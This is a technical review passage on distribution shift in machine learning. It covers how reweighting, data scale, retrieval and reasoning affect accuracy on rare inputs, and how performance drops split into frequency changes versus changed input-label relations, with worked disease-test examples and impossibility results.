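Class weights raised worst-group accuracy by 32 points on CheXpert and 12 on CelebA, so the claim that weights have no effect on deep networks is too strong. Yang and colleagues chose each model's settings and stopping point by its worst-class accuracy, which favours stopping while weights still help. On average across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below the best achievable when training stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when it stopped at the highest overall accuracy.

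Yang and colleagues also balanced the data separately for the earlier layers and for the last layer. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points relative to ERM, for their four types of shift:

| Type of shift | Balancing the earlier layers' training | Balancing the last layer's training |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
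| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For the first two types, balancing changed how the network used its features but did not make the features themselves more useful. This is the best evidence for a compromise between the two sides, in which reweighting can change a large network's decisions but shows little sign of teaching it to recognise anything new. Under attribute imbalance, where some attributes are rare, better features help slightly but a better last layer does not. Neither form of balancing helped with attributes that never occur in training.

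Across models, worst-group accuracy also had a strong negative correlation with worst-case precision, which is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, for the class where that share is lowest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are sick. A test that detects 60% of them and gives false alarms for 2% of healthy patients produces 120 correct alarms and 196 false ones, so 38% of its alarms are right. The earlier test, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, has a worst-group accuracy of 90% rather than 60%, but only 15.5% of its alarms are right. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

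### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Existing experiments vary several things at once, including the network, the penalty, the stopping rule and the data. A decisive experiment would train the same large networks on the same examples either without weights, with importance weights or with group DRO, and continue long after the training error reached zero. It would repeat this with and without batch normalisation and at several strengths of L2 penalty. One additional arm would discard common examples, and another would use Wang and colleagues' loss.

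At regular intervals, the researchers would record the training loss and each group's test accuracy. They would also fit a new last layer to each saved network, using the same separate, balanced data each time. If weights change only the last layer, this step should nearly eliminate the differences in group accuracy between networks trained with different weights. If weights change the features, the differences should remain. If the critics are right about the long run, the original networks' group accuracies should also converge as the training loss approaches zero.

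The experiment would need a second task that the networks cannot fit completely, since much of modern training involves such tasks. The 8-billion-parameter language model trained with DoReMi's proportions still had an average loss of 1.40, far from zero. Such a model can still reduce its errors on some examples by making more on others, so the argument from perfect fitting gives no reason to expect weights to lose their effect on it. Byrd and Lipton's small image networks, which fitted 10,000 photographs over hundreds of epochs, are a poor guide to how such models behave.

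## Whether scale removes the dependence on frequency

A rare item can still appear many times in a large enough training set. If one document in a million mentions a certain village, a corpus of 10 million documents mentions it about 10 times, and a corpus of 10 billion about 10,000 times. Very large models might therefore learn rare things almost as well as common ones. Frequency shifts would then be nearly harmless, because accuracy would differ little between groups.

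### Reasons to expect scale to help

Larger models learn more from the same text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of the language model BLOOM with 560 million to 176 billion parameters and found that accuracy on rarely mentioned facts rose steadily with size.

Larger corpora help too. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) compared models of about the same size trained on 10 million or 100 million words. The models trained on the larger corpus did better on words that appeared the same small number of times in training, even though those words were ten times rarer relative to the size of the corpus.

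A model that has learned a rule may also be able to handle a case it has never seen, just as someone who knows how English forms plurals can form the plural of a noun they have just learned. A model that can search documents can look up an obscure fact when a user asks about it.

Scale may not remove the dependence on frequency, mainly because a larger corpus also contains kinds of examples that a smaller one lacked. Feldman's argument about examples that occur only once applies again to whatever is rare in the larger corpus.

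### Multiplying by 23 and by 24

A model that has learned to multiply should do it equally well with common and uncommon numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurs. In the arithmetic problems, the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They measured the performance gap:

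$$\Delta=\text{Acc}(\text{most frequent }10\%)-\text{Acc}(\text{least frequent }10\%)$$

For arithmetic, frequency in this table means how often the first number occurs. For conversions between units of time, it means how often the number occurs within a few words of the unit.

| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | Average accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
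| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. All the numbers were among the 200 most frequent in the Pile, and even the rarer ones occurred millions of times, so a large absolute count was not enough to remove the difference.

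The difference can disappear when a task is easy enough, as in the last row. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and GPT-J did this almost perfectly regardless of frequency. Two smaller models had smaller gaps in arithmetic than GPT-J because they solved few problems of any kind. A gap can therefore widen as models improve and then close as they approach perfect accuracy, so a single measurement doesn't show whether it is growing or shrinking.

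Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easier to multiply, which could explain part of the gap. The figures are also out of date, because two-digit multiplication is no longer a demanding test for leading models. The experiment is still a good example of how a respectable average can hide a strong dependence on frequency.

### Facts that few documents mention

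Facts are a harder case for scale because most of them do not follow from a rule. Dante's birthplace, for example, cannot be worked out from the birthplaces of other poets. Kandpal and colleagues took questions from the standard datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 such documents, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

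These counts are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Questions about rare facts might also be harder, but people who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents.

The researchers then chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from a corpus called C4, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, which made the model trained on the rest slightly worse overall, but the result is still good evidence that the relevant documents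 themselves raise accuracy. The experiment only compares having the documents with having none, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would rise if a question had 100 relevant documents instead of 10.

The BLOOM figures suggest a simple model in which accuracy rises by about 10 points each time the number of relevant documents, n, grows tenfold:

$$\text{acc}(n)\approx a+b\log_{10}n,\qquad b\approx 10\text{ points}$$

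Suppose a common fact appears in a share p_c of the documents and a rare one in a share p_r. In a corpus of N documents, the counts are Np_c and Np_r, and the difference in accuracy is

$$b\log_{10}(Np_c)-b\log_{10}(Np_r)=b\log_{10}\frac{p_c}{p_r}$$

If the common fact is 1,000 times as frequent as the rare one, the accuracy gap is 30 points in a corpus of any size, because collecting ten times as much text of the same kind raises accuracy on both facts by 10 points. The gap narrows only when accuracy on common facts approaches its ceiling, or when training on more text changes the curve itself, as the *LongTail-Swap* comparison suggests it can.

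Collecting text from different sources may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that they mostly covered the same facts well and the same facts badly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over 5 million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match the accuracy of people or of a strong specialised system. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 instead, and both figures are too far beyond the data to count as forecasts. But the trend does show that making BLOOM larger was a very inefficient way to teach it rare facts.

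The same question arises for image models and concepts such as a species of bird or a type of aircraft. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often concepts occur in large collections of captioned images with how well models classify, retrieve and generate images of them. It concludes that good performance on a concept requires exponentially more data, the same kind of relation as in the formula above. However, counting concepts does not separate the effect of rarity from that of visual difficulty, since rare species may also be harder to tell apart.

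### Looking up rare facts

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if the answer is in its prompt. Retrieval augmentation searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues first tested the ideal case, giving GPT-Neo models the part of a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Accuracy rose greatly, especially for rare facts. The models then did best on questions with few relevant training documents, as people had, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

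Using BM25, a standard keyword search, to find three paragraphs for each question also raised accuracy at every level of frequency. The gain was largest for rare facts, and the models no longer did badly on them. Some dependence on frequency remained because the search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact. Retrieval is the best-supported remedy for rare facts, but it works only if the fact is in a document that the system can search.

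Some questions also require reasoning about what the system finds. To say whether an obscure composer could have owned a telephone, a model needs to know when the composer lived and when telephones existed. *CoLoTa* (2025) introduces a dataset of commonsense questions about little-known subjects, on the grounds that earlier studies focused on recalling facts. A model might fail such a question because it lacks the fact or because it reasons less well about unfamiliar subjects, and supplying the fact would show which.

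Retrieved text can help with rare words too. Algayres and colleagues gave their small models one training sentence containing a rare word before testing whether they could recognise the word's correct use. For words seen fewer than eight times in training, accuracy rose for 15 of the 16 models, by up to 13 points. But the extra sentence usually made the models worse on common words and on grammar, so a system using this method would need a rule for when a word is rare enough to need it.

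### Uncommon tasks and improbable answers

A task can be rare even when every word in it is common. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compared pairs of tasks that are about equally difficult but occur with very different frequencies in text from the internet. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding works the same way for every shift, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the others. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had these accuracies:

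| Common task | Rare task | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | Decode a shift of 2 | 82% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Apply the same rule with an invented ending | 39% | 13% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no particular use. In the cipher and Pig Latin tests, the prompts explained which version to use and gave an example, so retrieving the instructions would not have helped. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of test words correctly, so spelling was not the problem.

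GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does, which would change how often each shift appears.

The probability of the answer mattered as well. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the result was a likely sentence and 53% accurate if it was an improbable sequence. Its failures at decoding ciphers were sometimes fluent sentences that had little to do with the message. Bayes' rule gives one way to understand this:

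$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})\ \propto\ P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model that decodes imperfectly calculates that the correct answer fits the coded message 100 times better than some familiar sentence does. If the familiar sentence is 1,000 times more probable as ordinary text, the model will favour it by 10 to 1. A better decoder that calculates a fit a million times better for the correct answer would favour that answer by 1,000 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to the disease test at low prevalence.

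### A model trained to reason

If imperfect execution is the problem, working step by step should help. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early test of this because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their experiments with o1 and found that the large differences between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. When joining letters, o1 was 100% accurate on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

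This was partly because the tests had become too easy. When o1 had to sort words that all began with the same letter, it was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers with improbable answers, it did better with the common shift of 13 than with the rare shift of 12. The probability of the answer also still mattered. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

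The model also used far more tokens to decode the rare cipher and to join second letters than it did on the common versions of those tasks, even though its accuracy was almost the same. Token use was similar for the other three kinds of task. Reasoning can therefore turn a difference in accuracy into a difference in token use, which a developer who measured only accuracy would miss. If rare tasks became more common in use, the model's answers might stay just as good while the cost of running it rose.

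Developers have since released much stronger reasoning models, and o1's accuracies are little evidence of how well they perform. But a gap that seemed closed reopened on harder problems, which is a reason to test newer models on tasks they do not already solve perfectly.

### Words seen once or twice

More recent studies have tested models on rare words with better controls. For *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres and colleagues counted the words in each model's training corpus. They tested eight types of model, each at two training sizes, 10 million and 100 million words. A much larger model wrote pairs of sentences, such as one about a cat sleeping and one about a boat sailing. Swapping the nouns produces two wrong sentences, and a tested model passes if it gives the correct sentences higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

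The researchers tested grammar in similar ways. One test swaps forms of a word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and another swaps singular and plural nouns so that they no longer agree with a nearby verb, pronoun or determiner. The table shows how much lower accuracy was for the rarest words than for the most common:

| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
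| Meaning | −31.9 points | −29.1 points |
| Word form | −19.9 points | −17.5 points |
| Agreement | −12.6 points | −7.9 points |

More data reduced all three drops, though it reduced the drop in meaning only slightly. For agreement, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was no longer statistically significant in the models trained on the larger corpus. We would expect this pattern if models learn agreement rules that apply to any noun but have to learn each word's meaning from the sentences that contain it. Even so, models scored well above chance on words they had seen only once, perhaps because parts of those words also occur in other words.

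The type of model also mattered more for rare words. On the test of meaning, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common. Two models that perform equally well on ordinary text may therefore perform very differently when rare words become more frequent.

### Grammar with rare words

These models had only about 125 million parameters. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested much larger ones, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 with up to 72 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical contrasts, they generated 1,000 pairs of sentences at three levels of word frequency. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model should assign it the higher probability. Words at the highest frequency level occur about 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words, and those at the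 lowest about 16 to 160 times.

Rare words made all the sentences much less probable, but the models usually still gave the correct one a higher probability. Average accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with the rarest words than with common ones. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because many of the word combinations were probably new to the models. In a large collection of American English, 86% of the word pairs in the rarest sentences never occurred.

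However, scale did not consistently reduce the remaining gap. Llama's larger base model lost 1.4 points and its smaller one lost 1.9, but Qwen's larger model lost more than its smaller one (1.6 points compared with 0.6), as did Gemma's (2.6 compared with 1.9). These differences are small, and the frequencies came from a general word list rather than the models' training data.

The average also hides large differences between grammatical constructions. White and Arase questioned the models in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences, compared them again after adding a statement that the sentence was grammatically acceptable, and asked about each sentence separately, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether it was grammatical. Adding the statement reduced the base models' average gap between common words and the rarest words from 1.5 points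 to 0.8. For the other two methods, the table shows the change in accuracy from common words to the rarest words, averaged over six base models:

| What the model has to know | Comparing sentence probabilities | Asking "Yes" or "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb can be passive | −14.1 points | −15.1 points |
| Whether a verb can leave out its object | −1.6 points | −14.4 points |
| Whether a verb can mean causing a change | −0.1 points | −9.2 points |
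| Which gender a noun has | −7.5 points | −8.5 points |
| Which verb form agrees with a noun before a relative clause | +9.1 points | +5.0 points |

A model has to know something about the particular verbs to recognise that "readjust" can be passive but "flounce" normally cannot. Agreement depends on visible endings, and rare words sometimes made it easier by removing misleading associations between common words. Models therefore handle rare words better when they can apply a general rule than when they need to know details of each word.

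The testing method could hide the effect of word frequency. When the researchers compared sentence probabilities, accuracy on verbs that leave out their objects barely changed with rarer words, partly because the models were only 66.6% accurate even with common ones. When the researchers asked the models directly, accuracy was 87.0% with common words and fell by 14.4 points with the rarest. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4, which its developers had trained further to answer users, averaged 58.9% when tested by sentence probabilities and 88.3% when asked directly. Researchers who use only one method can therefore mistake a weakness of the test for a property of the model.

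Some of the drop reflects faults in the sentences. Three native speakers judged 720 sentence pairs from 12 constructions. In the eight constructions where models had declined, the speakers also found rare words harder, and they could not decide on 32.5% of the pairs with the rarest words, compared with 15.6% of those with common words. The models' accuracy on these pairs fell by 6.7 points from common to rare words, but by 4.2 points when the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers had chosen the intended sentence. More than a third of the measured decline may therefore come from confusing sentences.

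### When context hides the effect of frequency

A common word can have a rare meaning. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is obliged to be there or that the speaker has concluded he is there. In adult American English, about 84% of uses of "must" express obligation or something similar, while about 83% of uses of "may" express possibility rather than permission. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) asked in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* whether language models favour the more common meanings.

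One study averaged a model's internal representations for each meaning of each verb, then assigned each new use to the meaning with the closer average. Without earlier sentences for context, GPT-2 correctly identified 99% of the uses of "must" that expressed an obligation but only 8% of those that expressed a conclusion. Pythia, the largest model in the study at 6.9 billion parameters, scored 98% and 19%. On a different set of sentences with carefully written context, GPT-2 scored 97% on both meanings and Pythia 93% on both.

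The change from writing to speech shows why this matters. In a collection of conversations with young children, 65% of uses of "must" express a conclusion, compared with 16% in adult text. If GPT-2's accuracy on each meaning stayed the same, its average accuracy would be:

| | Adult text | Speech to children |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 84.4% | 39.9% |
| With helpful context | 97% | 97% |

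A test with helpful context would therefore make the frequency shift look harmless, even though accuracy would halve for users who wrote short, ambiguous sentences. The comparison is imperfect because the sentences with and without context came from different sources. But including the preceding lines from real conversations with children also raised GPT-2's accuracy on conclusions, from 26% to 75%.

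RoBERTa, which can use the words before and after the verb, was at least 87% accurate on every meaning in the set of sentences where GPT-2 identified only 8% of conclusions. In the conversations with children, RoBERTa's lowest score without context was 72%. GPT-2 and Pythia read from left to right, so their representation of "must" cannot include the words that follow. Some of their apparent preference for common meanings is therefore due to this missing information.

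A second measure still showed the effect of frequency when context was available. For the larger models, "must" was more predictable in contexts that called for an obligation, and "may" was more predictable in contexts that called for a possibility. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a good model of ordinary text should assign higher probability to common uses than to rare ones. But the preference remains in the model and could affect its choice when the context is unclear. Başar and colleagues took the frequencies of the meanings from studies of other texts, so they could not check them against each model's training data.

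### Separating rarity from difficulty

Most of these studies compare naturally common things with naturally rare ones. Rare words often have more specialised meanings, and rare facts may appear in less reliable documents, so frequency may not be the only cause of lower accuracy. Matched tasks, such as the shift ciphers, control for difficulty but leave the training text unchanged. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues changed the training text, but only for facts, and only by removing every relevant document.

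A more decisive experiment would add invented words, facts and procedures to a training corpus. Researchers would randomly choose which appeared once, 10 times, 100 times or 1,000 times, so that the rare ones were no harder on average than the common ones. They would then train models of several sizes on corpora of several sizes. Keeping each item's count fixed as the corpus grew would show whether models trained on more text can learn an item from fewer exposures. Researchers could also increase the counts in proportion to the corpus, to measure what a developer gains from simply collecting more text.

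Each model would answer questions with and without retrieved documents, and with different limits on how long it could reason. The researchers would record the accuracy and cost of each answer and include problems hard enough that no model solved them all. Developers of the largest models would probably have to run this experiment themselves, because outsiders cannot insert examples into the training data and often cannot count what it contains.

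If scale removes the dependence on frequency, the largest models should do nearly as well after 10 exposures as after 1,000, even on the hard problems. If the relation stays logarithmic, larger corpora should raise accuracy on both rare and common items but leave the gap between them about the same. The answer could easily differ between kinds of knowledge. A model can apply a rule of grammar to a word it has never seen, but it can't work out the birthplace of an invented person from a rule, so a model of any size would need to have read it in training or be able to look it up.

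## Whether real shifts are changes of frequency alone

A larger training set does not help if the same input needs a different label where the model is used. Most of the corrections described so far assume this does not happen. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) state the assumption in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They describe each image by its attributes, such as the shape and colour of an object or the hospital that took a scan, and assume that only the frequencies of these attributes change between training and use, while the process that turns a combination of attributes into an image stays the same. Their comparison of 19 methods on six datasets therefore cannot show what happens when that process changes, or when the correct label for an input changes.

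### Splitting a drop in accuracy into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a changed relation between input and label. Let r_train(x) be a model's average loss on input x when the labels follow the training relation, and r_use(x) its average loss on the same input in the new setting. The two can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that concentrates on those inputs:

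$$p_S(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)+p_{\text{use}}(x)}$$

The change in risk is then the sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[r_{\text{train}}]}_{\text{more frequent hard inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_{\text{use}}-r_{\text{train}}]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[r_{\text{use}}]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_{\text{use}}]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

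A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones provides estimates of the weights. With samples of equal size, each old example's weight is its probability of being new, and each new example's weight is its probability of being old. Unlike importance weights, these never exceed 1. The method also needs labels for some of the new examples, though far fewer than training a new model would require.

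Model A is an example of this if each group counts as a single input. It is wrong on 3% of the common group and 40% of the rare one. The rare group's share rises from 5% to 50%. In the second column, the error rate on the common group also rises, from 3% to 10%.

| Part of the increase in errors | Frequencies change | Frequencies and relation change |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent hard inputs | 2.66 points | 2.66 points |
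| Changed relation | 0 | 6.15 points |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 13.99 points | 11.34 points |
| Total | 16.65 points | 20.15 points |

In the first column, most of the increase counts as "unfamiliar inputs", although 5% of the training examples came from the rare group. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and third parts can be somewhat arbitrary. Only the middle part tests the assumption.

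Each part suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues illustrated this by using US census data to predict whether people have a job. When they trained a model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, it was 69% accurate on the general population, and the first part was sizeable. Reweighting the same training data raised accuracy to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, accuracy was 66% and the third part dominated. Reweighting cannot supply missing ages, but training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the middle part is large, the suggested remedy is new labels or new information about each person.

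### WhyShift

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to real records. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. They trained 22 kinds of model in one place or year and tested them in others, covering more than 86,000 configurations. The table shows seven examples, chosen to cover a wide range of shifts. The drops are for XGBoost, and r², computed across all the models, is the share of variation in accuracy on the new data that accuracy on the original data explains.

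| Task | Change | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed relation | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income of at least $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
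| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by resampling Californians of different ages, so it is close to a pure frequency shift, but performance still fell by 11 points. Among the natural shifts, only those over time came mainly from changes in the inputs. Accuracy on the original data also predicted accuracy on the new data much better in the last two rows than in the others.

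A changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of 169 pairs of places or years, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction instead says that 80% of the drops were primarily due to a changed relation. The paper is also unclear about which pairs these percentages cover. It describes all 169 as having drops above 8 points, but 169 is also the total number of pairs in its natural settings, including the New York pair with a drop of 6.4. Whichever figure is right, changed relations were common in these data.

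Some older benchmarks fit the assumption better. Liu and colleagues took five tabular datasets often used to study demographic groups, trained a model on the largest group in each, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They measured relative regret, the percentage by which the model's error exceeds the lowest error the same kind of model could achieve on the new group. An error of 12% where 10% was possible would be a relative regret of 20%. Relative regret was small on all five datasets, so the relation between inputs and labels had largely carried over between groups. Gardner and colleagues used the same five datasets to compare decision trees with robust methods, so their results are better evidence about changes in proportions than about changes in that relation.

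In WhyShift, the ranking of methods varied between shifts, and methods for unbalanced data did about as well as plain XGBoost. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a version revised in November 2024, again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift and that robust methods did no better than standard ones. For DRO, the type of model and its settings mattered more than the set of distributions or its size. WhyShift covers only economic and traffic data, but researchers could repeat the decomposition on the 15 further tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which include some from health care and education.

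### Frequency shifts that look like changed relations

WhyShift's percentages do not show how many shifts are more than changes of frequency. The decomposition holds the input fixed and checks whether the label's probability has changed, which also happens under label shift. When the prevalence in the disease test falls from 50% to 2%, the error rate stays at 10%, but a positive result is now wrong 84.5% of the time instead of 10%. The decomposition therefore attributes a 9.4-point increase in error to a changed relation and an equal decrease to the inputs. Cai and colleagues note that the data can be split by label instead of by input. All three parts are then zero for the disease test, which correctly identifies label shift. Running both versions on the WhyShift data would show how many of the changed relations are label shift.

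A hidden variable can have the same effect. If c is something the records leave out, then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c\mid x)$$

and the left side changes whenever the frequency of c does, even if P(y|x,c) stays the same. Suppose that 70% of managers who speak English well earn over $50,000, compared with 30% of other managers. If 90% of managers speak it well in one place and 20% in another, the share of managers with high incomes is 66% in the first and 38% in the second. A model without information about language would show a changed relation, although only the proportions of two groups differ.

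Liu and colleagues found something like this when they compared California with Puerto Rico. The relation between the recorded features and income differed most among college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance and education. They suspected that language was the reason, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census database. This reduced the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1, but made no significant difference between California and South Dakota. Cai and colleagues had earlier created a similar case by leaving education out of the employment data. A model trained in West Virginia was 61% accurate in Maryland without education and 70% accurate with it.

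These results partly support the assumption, since relations may be stable once a model has the right information. But a developer can't reweight groups that the data do not identify. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates bounds on how badly a language model could perform for a given strength of the omitted variables. In its experiments, using these bounds in training improved performance under real shifts more than standard corrections did.

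Liu and colleagues expect changes in the relation between inputs and labels to be rarer with images and text, because a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it. They did not test this, but it is consistent with an experiment by Cai and colleagues on satellite images. The training images were from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the two sets had different proportions of world regions. For a standard network, the largest parts of the drop in performance came from changes in how often the network's features occurred. Cai and colleagues also tested a network trained to make old and new images hard to tell apart. This reduced those parts, but the part due to a changed relation became much larger, and the network did no better overall. One possible reason is that hiding the differences between old and new images also removed information the network needed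 to label them.

### Two explanations for one alarm rate

The decomposition needs labels from the new setting. Many developers have only inputs, and these can be consistent with very different situations. Suppose that a clinic uses the disease test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and that the share of positive results falls from 50% to 11.6%. Prevalence may have dropped to 2%. Or half the patients may still be sick, with the test now detecting only 13.2% of them, since 0.5 × 13.2% + 0.5 × 10% is also 11.6%. For 10,000 patients:

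| | Prevalence 2%, sensitivity 90% | Prevalence 50%, sensitivity 13.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 180 | 660 |
| False alarms | 980 | 500 |
| Sick people the test clears | 20 | 4,340 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15.5% | 56.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 51.6% |

Black-box shift estimation, which calculates the new prevalence from the alarm rate and the old error rates, gives 2% in both cases. In the second case, the clinic would tell the people it clears that their risk is 0.2% when it is actually 49%. There are also many explanations in between. If specificity is still 90%, every prevalence π from 2% upwards fits the alarm rate with a sensitivity of

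$$0.1+\frac{0.016}{\pi}$$

More detailed results can sometimes help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the laboratory reports strong and weak positives separately, and that 60% of sick people and 2% of healthy people used to get strong ones. If only prevalence has changed, about 32 of 1,000 patients should now have a strong positive. If the disease has instead become harder to detect, so that only 1% of sick people get a strong positive, the number should be about 15.

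Unlabelled test results can reveal that something other than prevalence has changed only if the results of the sick people whom the test misses differ in some way from those of healthy people. Suppose that 96% of sick patients have a new variant that the test cannot detect, so their results look like those of healthy people, while the other 4% get the same results as sick people did before. If the test used to flag 90% of sick people and flags 10% of healthy people, its sensitivity falls to 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 10%, or 13.2%. If half of all patients are sick, 2% of patients have results like those of the old sick group and 98% have results like those of healthy people. A fall in prevalence to 2% would produce the same distribution, so no number of unlabelled results can distinguish the two changes, however finely the laboratory grades them. Unlabelled data can therefore rule out label shift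 as the full explanation but cannot confirm it.

### Impossibility results

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved limits of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They considered a learner that has labelled training examples but only unlabelled ones from the new setting, and studied three assumptions:

1. The inputs have similar distributions in the two settings.
2. Some classifier in the chosen set has a low error in both.
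3. The relation from input to label is the same in both, as in covariate shift.

If either of the first two assumptions fails, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the other two, so covariate shift alone is a weak assumption. The earlier theorem that covariate shift is manageable when every new input could also have occurred in training still holds, because it assumes unlimited training data. With a finite sample, most possible inputs may never have appeared, and knowing that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged helps little for inputs whose labels nobody has observed. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe cases where most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new setting,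 which are usually cheaper.

Ben David and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of tasks the learner cannot tell apart, reweighting greatly helps on one and does serious harm on the other. The disease test illustrates this with class weights. As noted earlier, a fall in positive results to 11.6% fits a prevalence of 2% under label shift and 19.3% under covariate shift. A classifier corrected for 2% prevalence classifies everyone as healthy, which raises accuracy from 90% to 98% under label shift but lowers it from 90% to 80.7% under covariate shift.

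Merely measuring a model's accuracy without labels is no easier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that one can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the new setting only if the available information determines the new relation between inputs and labels completely. With two classes, the reason is simple. Take two classifiers that disagree on a single input x. The difference between their accuracies is

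$$P_{\text{use}}(x)\,\big[P_{\text{use}}(1\mid x)-P_{\text{use}}(0\mid x)\big]$$

so anyone who could calculate the accuracy of every classifier could also calculate the probability of each label for every input.

No single method can work under both label shift and covariate shift. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is validated at 50% prevalence, and its alarm rate then falls from 55% to 21.4%. Its accuracy is now 80.2% if the cause is label shift, but 87.4% if it is covariate shift. Garg and colleagues use two bell curves to illustrate this and state that the errors under the two kinds of shift differ for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because the errors are equal if the training classes are balanced and the boundary lies midway between the curves, though a developer cannot count on such symmetry.

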